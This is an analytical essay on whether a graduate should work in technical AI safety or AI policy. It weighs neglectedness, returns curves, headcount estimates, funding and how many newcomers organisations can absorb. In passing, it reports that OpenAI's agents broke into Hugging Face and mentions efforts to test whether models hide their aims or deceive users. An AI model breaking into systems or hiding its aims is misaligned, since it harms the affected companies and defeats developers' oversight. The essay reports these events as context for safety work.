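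His exceptions include problems that nobody has a way to attack, such as teleportation. Some critics would put technical safety among them. In 2022 a commenter on Kwa's essay cited the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, as seeing no promising way to attack the core problem. On AI policy, another commenter cited Luke Muehlhauser, who had looked into many AI governance proposals, as saying that almost all of them were as likely to do harm as good. If either view is right, the k for that field could be close to zero, and having few people in it would not make up for that.

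### How well the historical record fits

If returns are logarithmic and resources grow exponentially, output should rise in a straight line over time. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, looked for this pattern in real data. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had reported in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources behind them grew exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States have also risen roughly in a straight line despite exponentially growing resources. But Cotton-Barratt accepts that other causes may have contributed to the drug figures, and drug approvals are only a rough measure of health.

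His industrial examples need more assumptions. Each time a factory doubles the total it has produced, its cost per unit tends to fall by a fixed percentage. This follows from logarithmic returns if spending on learning is proportional to production and if improvements multiply, so that two breakthroughs that each halve the cost together cut it to a quarter. Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, fits if chip production also grows exponentially. However, this measures progress in percentages. Returns look very different in absolute terms, because each doubling of the transistors on a chip adds more of them than the last.

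He also cites quality of life, which rises roughly with the logarithm of consumption, though this is very different from research or lawmaking. For medical research, he assumes that funding grows by 3% a year while healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, so each 3% increase in funding adds about 0.6 months. Doubling the funding would then add about 14 months. This calculation assumes the law, so it does not test it.

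The result most relevant to AI comes from Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with its total number of contributors. He found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields but a square-root relationship in young ones. Cotton-Barratt isn't sure that counting first-rate contributors measures progress well, but his own theory also doesn't hold at the start of a field, where returns may be higher than the law predicts.

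Other curves are possible. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* (2024) reports that Open Philanthropy modelled the returns to GiveWell's funding with a curve on which marginal value is proportional to N^−0.375. The table gives the value of an extra person or dollar after a field grows tenfold, as a share of its value before.

| Returns | Value after tenfold growth |
|---|---|
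| Logarithmic | 10% |
| Square root | 32% |
| Open Philanthropy's curve for GiveWell | 42% |
| Constant | 100% |

Under the scoring system described earlier, a field that grows tenfold loses two points for neglectedness. With square-root returns, it should lose only one point overall. Technical safety and AI policy are both young, so the standard penalty for crowding may be too large for them. There is little evidence for this, though, and no one has measured how quickly returns diminish in either field.

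### Past, present and future effort

Cotton-Barratt's z is all the effort people have ever put into a problem, while the scoring table at 80,000 Hours counts current staff and annual spending. If two fields have grown at the same steady rate, this difference doesn't affect how they compare, because the field with twice the staff also has twice the accumulated work.

The difference between counting current staff and counting accumulated work matters when fields have different histories. Suppose two fields each have 1,000 staff and the same k. One has doubled every two years, so it has accumulated about 2,900 person-years of work. The other has had 1,000 staff for twenty years, so it has accumulated 20,000. They get the same neglectedness score, but the next person-year is worth about seven times as much in the growing field.

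AI safety has grown quickly, so its stock of past work is small relative to its current workforce. If the field had 40 full-time workers in 2017 and 1,000 in 2025, with steady growth in between, they would have done about 2,400 person-years of work. Even if nobody new joined, 1,000 workers would double that total in less than two and a half years. On the cumulative version of the model, this would halve the value of another person-year.

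For much policy work, the number of people doing it now may be a better measure of neglectedness than the total work done so far, because past work becomes less useful over time. A published research result remains available to later researchers, but a briefing for a member of Congress loses most of its value when the member leaves, and someone has to brief the successor.

Future effort can also matter. 80,000 Hours admits it has no general way to handle problems that will attract much more work later, and suggests considering where resources are heading. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) builds expected effort into the log-uniform model for problems that yield no benefit until they are completely solved. An extra person-year on such a problem changes the outcome only if it brings total effort up to the amount needed to solve the problem. The paper's possible examples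 are some policy changes and open questions in AI alignment, the part of technical safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend.

In the earlier example, people have spent 1,000 person-years on a problem without success, with an upper limit of 100,000. If others will bring the total to 10,000 before some deadline, one additional person-year raises the chance of solving the problem in time by about 0.002%. This is a tenth of the figure for the next person-year when others' future work is ignored.

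The essay's main target is groups' tendency to overestimate their own importance. Suppose one group could add 2,000 person-years to those 10,000, and its best guess is that the problem takes 11,000. It might conclude that success depends on its effort. But if it is as uncertain as the model assumes, its effort raises the chance of success by about 4%. That can still be well worth doing when the stakes are high. The essay calls this attitude "moderate fatalism".

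### Thresholds, teams and groundwork

*Concave and convex altruism* (2022) traces the idea of neglectedness to diminishing returns and warns that some simple rules for doing good break down when returns increase. In an online essay on neglectedness, Donny Feng gives several reasons why returns might increase. Some work needs a large investment before it yields anything. People get better with practice. And some products become more valuable as others adopt them, which he thinks is true of AI safety laws. He expects most areas to follow an S-shaped curve, with slow progress at first, then rapid growth, then diminishing returns.

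Starting from nothing has its own difficulties. Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, describes finding animal welfare issues that seemingly nobody worked on, such as the welfare of rodents fed to pet snakes. He first saw this as an advantage but later realised that someone would have to pay the set-up costs. One of Kwa's commenters looked into adapting to extreme heat as a cause for donors and couldn't find any organisation to fund. The first AI policy specialist in a small country might likewise spend years finding money and contacts before influencing any law.

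Feng's main example of increasing returns, solar power, is less convincing. Investors put a record $386 billion into renewable energy in the first half of 2025, mostly into solar, but solar still supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity. He argues that more investment would lower costs and build up related industries, so a crowded field would still be a good choice. But an S-shaped rise in solar use over time doesn't show what one more dollar achieves, because adoption can speed up even as each extra donor changes less.

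Legislation gives a clearer example. Suppose a bill will pass once enough people work on it, and the number needed is equally likely to be anything from 41 to 60. The first 40 people achieve nothing, each of the next 20 raises the chance of passage by five percentage points, and anyone after that adds nothing. A new person would therefore help more by joining a campaign with 45 people than one with five, unless she expects many others to join the smaller one after her. Diminishing returns reappear if the number needed could plausibly be anything from 10 to 10,000, because the log-uniform model then applies. They can also reappear across a field whose bills need different amounts of work. Cotton-Barratt lists lobbying for a range of policy changes among the areas where he expects logarithmic returns.

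When teams need several skills, a field's total headcount doesn't show whether it is short of people like our graduate. Suppose every project in a technical safety group takes one theorist and one engineer, and the group has five theorists and three engineers. Another engineer would make a fourth project possible, but another theorist would add nothing. Doubling both kinds of staff would double the group's output. Economists usually use "diminishing returns" to mean that each addition of one input achieves less while the other inputs stay fixed, but *Against neglectedness* points out that many inputs to a cause change at once.

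Research can also create opportunities for later researchers. *Against neglectedness* notes that a field may need a lot of groundwork before people can find or take its easiest opportunities. For example, a good method for reading a model's internal reasoning could give hundreds of researchers useful work. This raises k in the formula. If k quadruples while the field triples in size, a newcomer adds a third more than she would have before the breakthrough.

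80,000 Hours replies that increasing returns are more likely within organisations than across whole problem areas. It says they might occur at very small scales within an area, but doubts this because the first people to explore a new problem also learn whether it is worth pursuing. The distinction makes sense for large fields, where dozens of organisations are at different stages and some may badly need their next hire even if the field as a whole shows diminishing returns. It is less helpful when a field has only one organisation, as in the small country.

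Organisations don't always have increasing returns either. In *Defining returns functions and funding gaps*, the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes research into how to do good, normally assumes diminishing returns, with each additional dollar having slightly less impact than the last. The discussion under *Returns functions and funding gaps* suggests that both views can be right, depending on whether an organisation knows about the money in advance. If it knows in January that it will have twice the money, it can plan a project that was previously out of reach. If the money arrives unexpectedly in June, it will probably go to lower-priority work. A comment, *On increasing and decreasing (marginal) returns*, adds that a donor who doesn't know how much money an organisation already has should average over the possibilities, which tends to smooth out any jumps in returns.

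A job applicant often knows more than that donor, because she can ask a team what it would do with one more person and whether a project is waiting for someone with her skills.

### When the smaller field is not the better choice

Even if returns diminish everywhere, neglectedness may not help someone choose. If all donors shared the same values, knew the same facts and equalised their marginal returns, small and large funded causes would offer the same marginal value. Causes with no money would be the worst, because donors would have left them unfunded only if even the first donation did less good there than elsewhere.

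Real donors and workers are far less coordinated than this, but many people in technical safety and AI policy did compare the two fields before choosing. So if our graduate judges the fields equally important and tractable, then learns that technical safety has three times the staff, she should raise her estimate of technical safety's value a little.

Larger problems can also absorb more effort before returns fall. *Against neglectedness* compares building a robust system of global governance with eliminating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease. Global governance involves vastly more work, so its easy parts should take longer to run out. The essay says we should expect bigger problems to have more people working on them, because a small problem with many workers would soon be solved. Much of AI policy is a governance task of this kind, and a few hundred people could be a lot for one narrow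 technical question but very few for international rules.

*Neglectedness is overrated* argues from history that many of the world's greatest improvements came in prominent causes that already had momentum. This is evidence of what large movements achieved in total, but not of what their last participants added. Crowds may also join a cause because it is about to win. One commenter replied that the usual view does not treat extra effort in a crowded cause as wasted, only as something to weigh against other uses of limited time and money.

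### Leverage in place of neglectedness

*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) proposes a new definition of tractability that works for any returns curve. It avoids an oddity of the standard definition, under which a problem with constant returns becomes more "tractable" as more people work on it.

Let X be progress on the problem and W the work done so far. Let X₀ be the progress that counts as a full solution and W₀ the total work it would take. They write the progress from one more unit of work as

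dX/dW = (X₀/W₀) × (dX/dW) ÷ (X₀/W₀)

The factor X₀/W₀ is the average progress per unit of work over the whole job, and measures how easy the problem is overall. The remaining factor is leverage, the progress from the next unit of work divided by that average.

Suppose a full solution takes 10,000 person-years, so the average person-year solves 0.01% of the problem. Suppose progress also follows a square-root curve, with 100 person-years solving 10% and 2,500 solving half. After 100 person-years, the next one solves about 0.05%, five times the average, so its leverage is 5. After 2,500, the next one solves about 0.01%, for a leverage of 1, and near the end leverage falls to 0.5. If returns were constant, leverage would be 1 throughout. If a bill passed only once a known number of people had worked on it, leverage would be zero until the last necessary person arrived and very high for that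 person.

A field can therefore offer high leverage even when many people already work in it. A policy team with forty staff that lacks one essential skill may offer the right recruit more leverage than a team of three would. MacAskill and colleagues consider the standard definitions perfectly sensible in many contexts, and the reference entry *ITN framework* recommends them where returns diminish, especially if they do so logarithmically. Leverage is also hard to calculate because it requires an estimate of W₀, and nobody knows how many person-years it would take to make advanced AI safe or to govern it well.

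### Why a harder problem can need more people

Two people can agree that a risk is grave but disagree about how hard it is to remove. Suppose 50 people work on it now. An optimist believes that 100 people would remove the whole risk, each removing 1%, and that any more would add nothing. A pessimist believes that it would take 10,000 people, each removing 0.01%. If removing the risk is worth almost any effort, the pessimist wants a hundred times as many people working on it as the optimist does, but expects the next recruit to achieve only a hundredth as much.

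The two views are consistent because they answer different questions. How many people a problem deserves depends on how long extra effort remains worthwhile. Whether one person should join now depends on what she would add at the field's current size, compared with what she could do elsewhere. If her work on another problem would be worth as much as removing 0.05% of this risk, the optimist would tell her to join and the pessimist would tell her to choose the other problem. As more people took the pessimist's advice, returns on the other problem would fall, and eventually this one would become the better choice.

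People who are about to join the field matter too. If the optimist expects 50 others to join next year, the easy problem will be solved without our graduate, and her 1% will make little lasting difference. Someone planning a long career has the same reason to be wary of skills useful only for a problem that others will probably have solved by the time she is forty.

Uncertainty about how hard a problem is makes the penalty for difficulty much smaller than in this example. If 1,000 person-years have been spent without success, then in Cotton-Barratt's model, raising the upper limit on difficulty from 100,000 to 10 million person-years halves the chance that the next person-year succeeds, from 0.022% to 0.011%. A graduate who fears that technical safety is far harder than most researchers believe could, without contradiction, want thousands more people in it and still go into policy herself.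 But unless she is fairly sure how hard it is, difficulty alone gives her only a modest reason to choose policy.

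## How many people do technical safety and policy work, and what the counts imply

How much our graduate should weigh crowding depends on how many people already do each kind of work, and most published figures are based on one person's estimates. In 2022 Stephen McAleese estimated that about 300 full-time equivalents worked in technical AI safety and about 100 in non-technical work, which includes policy, governance research and advocacy. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) raised those estimates to about 600 and 500. 80,000 Hours relied on McAleese for its figure of over a thousand people working full time on AI risk by 2025, so that figure doesn't independently confirm his.

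### How McAleese counted

He searched for organisations that work on AI safety, then used their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work to estimate how many FTEs each one had. He calls the final number for each organisation an intuitive guess. His first 2025 count had 620 technical and 489 non-technical FTEs. The revised count, which drops a duplicate entry, has 604 technical FTEs at 67 active organisations and 500 non-technical FTEs at 49. The largest technical team on the list, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, has 50 people, and many teams have fewer than five.

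McAleese also fitted curves to the years from 2010 to 2025, which show technical FTEs growing by about 21% a year and non-technical FTEs by about 30%. No comparable count for 2026 seems to exist, but another year of growth at those rates would have brought the totals to about 730 technical and 650 non-technical FTEs.

These growth rates are unreliable because McAleese assumed that each organisation had its present staff in every year since its founding. For example, he counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it began. His model gives about 50 FTEs for 2015, but a reader who was in the field at the time remembered at most 30, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. Overstating the early years makes growth look slower than it was.

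Policy work has probably grown faster than technical work since 2022, but by less than McAleese's estimates suggest. In those estimates, technical work doubled by 2025 while non-technical work grew fivefold. But 294 of the 489 non-technical FTEs on his published list are at organisations that already existed before 2023, and in 2022 he had put the whole non-technical field at about 100. Either the older organisations nearly tripled their staff or the 2022 estimate missed a lot of people. Organisations from before 2023 have 361 technical FTEs, much closer to the 300 he estimated in 2022.

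### Who is missing, and who may not belong

An academic who works on technical safety objected that McAleese had counted only the staff of organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety, while many university researchers study the same problems under other names. McAleese agreed, and gave the example of someone who splits her time between testing language models for general ability and developing ways to align them. She wouldn't appear in his figures at all. The academic added that many Chinese groups were missing, and that the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley had about 18 technical FTEs, where McAleese had put 10.

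The figures for AI companies look low too. McAleese lists 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, or 85 in all. In 2026 the leading companies declined to give the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson their own numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn, company websites and news reports. Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, which together employ more than 11,000, according to *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Mint's reprint of her column. The firm counted 119 of them at Anthropic, about three times McAleese's figure.

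Glass.ai used a much broader definition, which included people who keep systems secure or stop chatbots from feeding users' delusions, as well as fellows on temporary contracts and outsiders who report bugs for a reward. Even so, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimate too low. Anthropic said all its key teams do safety work. But the companies again declined to give their own figures, and they have an obvious interest in a larger number.

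The non-technical count has errors in both directions. McAleese counts 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a member of its staff thought that perhaps a quarter of its work bore on the governance of very advanced AI. He expected other broad institutes to be overcounted too. The list also includes people who don't do policy work in the usual sense, such as 15 at Open Philanthropy, which makes grants, and 20 at Epoch AI, which studies and forecasts AI trends.

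Yet the list includes no congressional staff, and the only US government body on it is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with ten people. It also covers universities thinly. McAleese found 45 researchers who used the label "AI governance" on Google Scholar in 2022 and over 300 in 2025. Anyone can add the label to a profile, so these are not FTEs, but many of the 300 must work at places he didn't count.

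McAleese's 2022 article put the number of technical researchers in 2016 below 50, while the 2025 version put it above 100. Another reader argued that if each new count keeps finding people who had been in the field for years, the true number today is probably 50 to 100% higher than the present figure. This inference is weak, because part of the revision came from a new rule that applies each organisation's current staff count to past years. The Glass.ai figures are better evidence of an undercount, at least at the companies.

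### Direct and indirect effort

Some people go further and argue that universities already contribute so much to AI safety that a list of specialist organisations is the wrong basis for a count. McAleese himself wrote in a 2024 discussion, *What happened to the 'only 400 people work in AI safety/governance' number*, that academic safety research had probably grown faster than the new specialist organisations.

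80,000 Hours usually leaves indirect effort, meaning helpful work done for other reasons, out of neglectedness and accounts for it under solvability. Defenders of this approach add that most problems benefit from such work, so AI safety should fall in the rankings only if it gets more of this help than other problems do. The adjustment is also largest for small fields, since outside help equivalent to 1,000 full-time workers would double the effort in a field of 1,000 people but hardly change a field of a million. Counting this help therefore makes AI safety look less neglected relative to climate change than the headcounts suggest, but perhaps not relative to another very small field.

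Suppose, as an invented example, that academics outside the listed organisations do as much for technical safety as 500 FTEs would. Total effort is then 1,104 FTEs rather than 604. An adviser could account for the academics by using the larger number for neglectedness. Or she could use the smaller number and lower her estimate of what a doubling achieves, because doubling the 604 would increase total effort by only 55%. With logarithmic returns, that would achieve about 63% as much as doubling total effort. Her estimates of what one more person adds would differ by about 15% between the two methods. If she ignored the academics in both the headcount and the value of a doubling, she would overestimate the value of a recruit by more than 80%.

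Indirect effort changes the choice between technical safety and policy only if it helps one more than the other. Machine learning departments and company engineers help technical safety, while law faculties and civil servants who regulate privacy, weapons or consumer products help policy. Nobody has measured either contribution. People who worry about catastrophe may do work that hardly anyone else attempts, such as checking whether a model is hiding its aims from its developers. If so, their work has its own returns curve, and the thousands of people doing related research barely affect how much one more person adds to it.

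### How much money there is

Funding totals are vaguer than headcounts. In 2026 an estimated 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide were distributing hundreds of millions of dollars a year for AI safety, and Coefficient Giving probably supplied well over half of that money. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* puts Coefficient Giving's grants since 2014 at more than $8 billion, but that figure includes global health, animal welfare and other causes. None of these totals separates technical work from policy or includes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

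Much more funding may be coming. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects new AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. His projection covered all causes and assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public. Anthropic has since done so at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their stakes, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offering price. KSL adds that many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

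If 1% of Berger's $40 billion went to AI safety, the field would receive another $400 million a year, which could double its philanthropic income. Its staff could not double nearly as fast, so the field would score as more crowded even if its organisations were short of people. The income would also be unstable because, as Stan points out, money for independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how highly investors value those companies.

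### The best division of people between two fields

Headcounts can help decide where the next person should go if we assume that returns are logarithmic. Let T be the number of people in technical safety and P the number in policy. Each field has its own k, which combines scale and solvability. The good that the two fields do together is

kₜ ln T + kₚ ln P

Someone who moves from technical safety to policy subtracts about kₜ/T from this total and adds about kₚ/P. The move is worthwhile as long as kₚ/P is larger. Each move makes policy a little more crowded and technical safety a little less, so the gap shrinks until

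kₜ/T = kₚ/P, or T/P = kₜ/kₚ

The best division therefore puts people into the two fields in proportion to how much good doubling each field's staff would do. If doubling the technical staff would do twice as much good as doubling the policy staff, two thirds of the people should do technical work.

By the same equation, a newcomer adds more in policy unless kₜ/kₚ is greater than T/P. With the 2022 estimates, T/P was 300/100, so technical safety was the better choice only if kₜ was more than three times kₚ. The threshold was 620/489, or 1.27, with the first version of the 2025 count, and is 1.21 with the revised version.

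A threshold of 1.21 says very little. On the 80,000 Hours scale it is worth about a sixth of a point, far too little to rank one field above the other. It also depends heavily on whom we count, as these alternatives show:

| Who counts | Technical | Policy | Threshold for kₜ/kₚ |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's estimates for 2022 | 300 | 100 | 3.00 |
| His revised count for 2025 | 604 | 500 | 1.21 |
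| The same, with the UK institute's 50 technical staff as policy workers | 554 | 550 | 1.01 |
| The same, with Glass.ai's figure for the AI companies | 892 | 500 | 1.78 |
| The same, with twice as many technical staff | 1,208 | 500 | 2.42 |

The third row changes the classification of a single employer. The institute tests models so that a government can decide what to do about them, which could reasonably be called policy work. In the fourth row, Glass.ai's count of 373 people replaces the 85 whom McAleese found at three of the same companies. This defines technical work broadly while still defining policy work narrowly. A fair comparison would add the officials, legislative aides and law professors who spend much of their time on AI. Adding about 240 of them would bring the threshold back to 1.21, and there could easily be that many in Washington and Brussels alone.

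The same equation shows how much is lost when people are divided poorly between the fields. If the two ks are equal, the total depends on T multiplied by P. In 2022, 300 people in technical safety and 100 in policy achieved as much as 346 people divided evenly, a loss equivalent to 54 workers. In 2025, 604 in technical safety and 500 in policy achieved as much as 1,099 divided evenly, a loss of only five. Unless the two ks are very different, an adviser who persuades twenty good people to enter either field does more than one who moves fifty from technical safety to policy.

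This makes the total number of people more important than the split, and historical comparisons for that total vary widely. A commenter on McAleese's article used ChatGPT to collect rough figures for large technical projects. About 2,000 researchers worked on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine, about 3,000 on the Human Genome Project and about 400,000 people on the Apollo programme. He concluded that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. Another reader replied that having too few people on AI safety would be much worse than having too many.

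Neither comment settles how much the next recruit adds. The genome project had a known goal and a method that worked, and its staff could divide the sequencing among about twenty centres. Nobody knows whether technical safety work can be divided that way. The comparison also doesn't cover policy, where success depends partly on opponents and timing.

### Has policy had too little attention?

80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised 2023) argued that people worried about advanced AI had historically paid less attention to policy than to technical solutions. McAleese's figures for 2022 fit that description, even if they exaggerate the gap. By 2025 the gap in headcount had mostly closed, so anyone who still recommends policy because fewer people work on it needs newer evidence or another reason.

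The article also estimated how many people US policy could use. It assumed that at least 20 senior offices would be involved in decisions about advanced AI and that each should have a senior person who understood the subject. If one in ten entrants reaches a senior post, about 200 people would need to enter policy careers. 80,000 Hours also wanted an academic field of dozens or perhaps hundreds of people. It thought returns would eventually fall enough that policy would no longer be a top option for the next person, but not for a long time.

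About 300 researchers now list AI governance on Google Scholar, roughly as many as 80,000 Hours hoped for, but it wanted them to concentrate on catastrophic risks and long-term effects, and many of them may not. The other half of the target is harder to check because it concerns people inside the US government, whom McAleese barely counted. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed share of entrants who reach senior posts. If that share were one in five, 100 people would be enough.

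Within policy, 80,000 Hours considered the governments of countries such as the United States and China more neglected than the leading AI companies. The counts in McAleese's list don't clearly support this. The list has 85 non-technical staff at government bodies in Britain, the European Union and the United States, but only 20 at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and none at Anthropic. However, 50 of the 85 work at the European AI Office, and ten work for the US government, which has far more to cover than a company with a team of similar size.

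In the same article, 80,000 Hours advised readers to prefer a policy job at a leading AI company to an equally senior one in Washington, even though Washington was the more neglected employer. It reasoned that companies had more influence over how AI was developing, and that each senior employee had more say because there were few of them.

The argument about influence has weakened since then. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI to delay the public release of its GPT-5.6 model, and OpenAI's chief executive told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer in the meantime. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, called this the clearest sign yet of a licensing regime for the most advanced models. An official who helps decide how such a regime works may now have more influence than a company employee who must comply with it.

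Yet experts were moving to AI companies instead. Hashim listed economists and philosophers who had left universities for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a former White House adviser on AI who had joined OpenAI. An entry-level economist at Anthropic earned nearly three times as much as a typical American professor of economics, philosophy or political science. Access to unreleased systems also attracted people. If low pay is the main reason experts stay out of government, then government work is neglected for a bad reason, which makes it more promising.

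The training on offer may also keep some people out of policy. By one count in 2025, only three of more than twenty full-time AI safety fellowships were meant for anyone other than researchers. Critics say this loses people who would make excellent government staff but only good researchers, and fills management and advocacy jobs with people who were selected for research. A manager with long experience of hiring in the field replied that he could teach a technical person to manage, but couldn't give an experienced manager enough technical understanding to set priorities. He added that people were already putting considerable effort into training for government work.

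This dispute is only partly relevant to our graduate's choice. "Research" in these counts includes research on policy, so a shortage of organisers, managers and advocates doesn't necessarily mean a shortage of policy workers. Leaders across the field who spoke to 80,000 Hours broadly agreed that many people in direct work, technical or not, should be recruiting and training others instead. If they are right, the next person might add most in a job outside both technical safety and policy.

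Headcounts also change slowly, while political opportunities can appear within weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. But when he met with one representative in Washington in September 2026, about six members of Congress came through asking basic questions. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a researcher at Anthropic had resigned with a public warning.

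If events like these doubled what policy staff could achieve, kₜ/kₚ would halve, which would matter as much as discovering that technical safety had twice as many people as McAleese thought. But a graduate who starts training now may not be ready for two or three years, and lawmakers may be less interested by then.

### The case for technical work

Lawmakers asked Soares, among other things, what they should do, and a good answer often depends on technical results. A law can require companies to check whether their models deceive users, but it will achieve little if nobody has a reliable test. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked two outside groups to investigate. One was Redwood Research, a technical nonprofit that Stan says is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. McAleese lists it with about ten FTEs. Officials who want to know what such systems did, and whether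 they could do it again, have few other people to ask.

Someone who takes this view can accept every headcount above and still choose technical safety if she believes that kₜ is somewhat more than 1.21 times kₚ, perhaps because one good test could support rules in dozens of countries. A reader of McAleese's article estimated that the number of people making AI more capable was rising by 30 to 40% a year, compared with McAleese's figure of 21% for technical safety. This growth strengthens the case for technical safety in one respect, because more capable systems give safety researchers more to study and less time to study it. But they also give regulators more to regulate, so faster growth could raise both kₜ and kₚ.

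The fact that policy needs technical answers is not enough by itself to favour technical work, because the dependence runs both ways. Companies may ignore a good safety method that costs them money unless a law or a customer requires it. Suppose that the good done depends on the two fields multiplied together:

c × Tᵃ × Pᵇ

Here c is a constant, and a and b measure how strongly the total depends on each field. One more technical worker increases the total by a fraction of about a/T, and one more policy worker by about b/P. The rule is the same as before, with a and b in place of the two ks. If the total depends equally on both fields, a newcomer still does slightly more good in the smaller one. But a severe imbalance does more harm when the fields depend on each other, because neither achieves anything if the other has no workers.

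The formula also treats technical and policy workers as separate groups, though much of the unmet demand seems to be for people who can do both kinds of work. In 2023, 80,000 Hours thought that AI policy probably needed more practitioners with a technical background. It guessed that much of the US government's demand for AI expertise was for machine learning engineers and other specialists, but that the government also wanted policy staff who understood the technology. Our mathematics graduate could become one of them. McAleese would probably count her as non-technical if she advised an agency on rules for testing models and as technical if she ran the tests, though both jobs might require much the same knowledge.

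## How fast organisations can take people in

Someone who would add a lot to a field still needs an organisation that can use her. Absorptive capacity is the number of new people that a field's organisations can employ, supervise and put to good use in a given period. Low capacity and diminishing returns can both limit what a newcomer contributes, but for different reasons. Suppose a research group has ten equally valuable questions to answer, and its only experienced researcher can supervise two newcomers, who take one question each. A third newcomer would add nothing this year, even though eight questions remain. If the group finds a second supervisor next year, she can start on one of them then, having lost only a year. Under diminishing returns, waiting would not help her, because her colleagues would already have taken the best questions.

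A graduate who finds a field crowded should consider another one, but if the field is only full for now, she might prepare and apply again, or do something that creates openings for other people. The formula k/N gives what a recruit adds once she is at work, so it applies only if an organisation can take her on.

### AI policy in 2017

In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017), Carrick Flynn thought that most people who wanted to help, even extremely talented ones, could not yet contribute directly to the field. He had recruited for the Future of Humanity Institute for over a year and managed its AI strategy programme, though he wrote in a personal capacity.

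The main obstacle was that nobody knew what to ask governments for. It was unclear whether they should tighten or loosen intellectual property law for machine learning, build a national AI laboratory, or make companies strictly liable for accidents. The answers depended on larger questions, such as how countries could avoid an arms race, which no one had stated clearly enough for an ordinary researcher to work on. Flynn called the work of making such questions answerable "disentanglement research". He had tried it and failed, and the only sign he knew that someone would be good at it was that they had already done it well. He expected much concrete policy research and most work on getting policies adopted to wait until such researchers made progress.

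The field also lacked institutional capacity. The Future of Humanity Institute alone had four operations posts to fill within a few months, and a research group struggles to grow without managers and administrators. A reviewer of Flynn's draft pointed out that these problems made each other worse. The field badly needed new institutions, but people could not tell which ones to build until someone had answered more of the basic questions.

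Flynn therefore advised most readers to study, build a career in government or another position of influence, and be ready to act at short notice. He expected progress on the basic questions to create work for dozens or hundreds of others, so the field might suddenly need many trained people after years of needing few.

The essay is now labelled "No longer endorsed", and its 2017 diagnosis, that the field lacked people who could say what the question was, is out of date. By April 2026 Kairos and Constellation believed that there were more good policy and technical ideas ready to use than there was coordination and political will to implement them. The same article announced their programme to train organisers, so they had a reason to stress the shortage of people over the shortage of ideas. But it seems plausible that the field is now shorter of people who can get ideas adopted, given that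 McAleese could list 49 organisations doing non-technical work by 2025.

### Too few supervisors

In technical safety, the tightest limit on hiring seems to be experienced researchers' time. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. He heard that many talented juniors were arriving, but that a senior researcher could guide only a few before quality fell, even where there was money to hire more. Organisations therefore looked for people who needed little supervision, usually researchers experienced enough to set their own direction.

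An employer can have good reasons to turn down junior researchers. Suppose, with invented figures, that supervising a junior takes time in which a senior researcher would have produced 2 units of research a year. A junior who produces only 1 unit a year is not worth hiring, even if he would produce 6 on his own after two years of training. An employer who was sure he would stay might accept the early loss, but he could leave for a better-paid job at an AI company as soon as he became useful. The field can therefore gain from training that no single employer wants to pay for, which is a reason for donors to fund fellowships.

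The interviewees preferred candidates they had already worked with or whom a trusted colleague recommended. They found this more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications. Fellowships help because an organisation can watch someone work for months. But able applicants whom nobody in the field knows are at a disadvantage, and if no one hires them, they won't gain the experience they need to supervise others later. This can prolong the shortage of supervisors.

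Internal headcount rules stopped some large organisations from hiring, even though they had people who could have managed more staff. The leading AI companies also relied heavily on their existing engineers to build safety methods into products, so outsiders had little chance at many of those jobs.

Teichman described his report as a synthesis of impressions, and he did not count how many interviewees held each view. MATS also depends on donations and has an interest in how donors see the problem. But MATS trains mostly junior researchers and gains little from reporting that employers can't absorb them, which makes the finding easier to believe.

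### How many people are waiting

Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reviewed what she could find on hiring in the field from roughly the previous three years. She reported that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships in 2026, and that many of these programmes accepted fewer than 3% of applicants. The number of fellows matches Kairos and Constellation's estimate, so both figures may come from the same source. Zurek had been around the field for only four months and asked more experienced people to check her work. She warned that much of her evidence came from a few organisations, especially MATS. Her account of the supervisor shortage relies largely on Teichman's.

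Training programmes could produce far more people than organisations can hire. As a rough illustration, suppose 200 senior researchers each supervise two juniors for two years. They have 400 juniors at any time, and half of these finish each year, so 200 places open annually. If 2,000 fellows want those places, nine in ten will have to look elsewhere. The example's total of 600 technical staff is close to McAleese's 2025 count, but nobody knows how many of the real staff can supervise.

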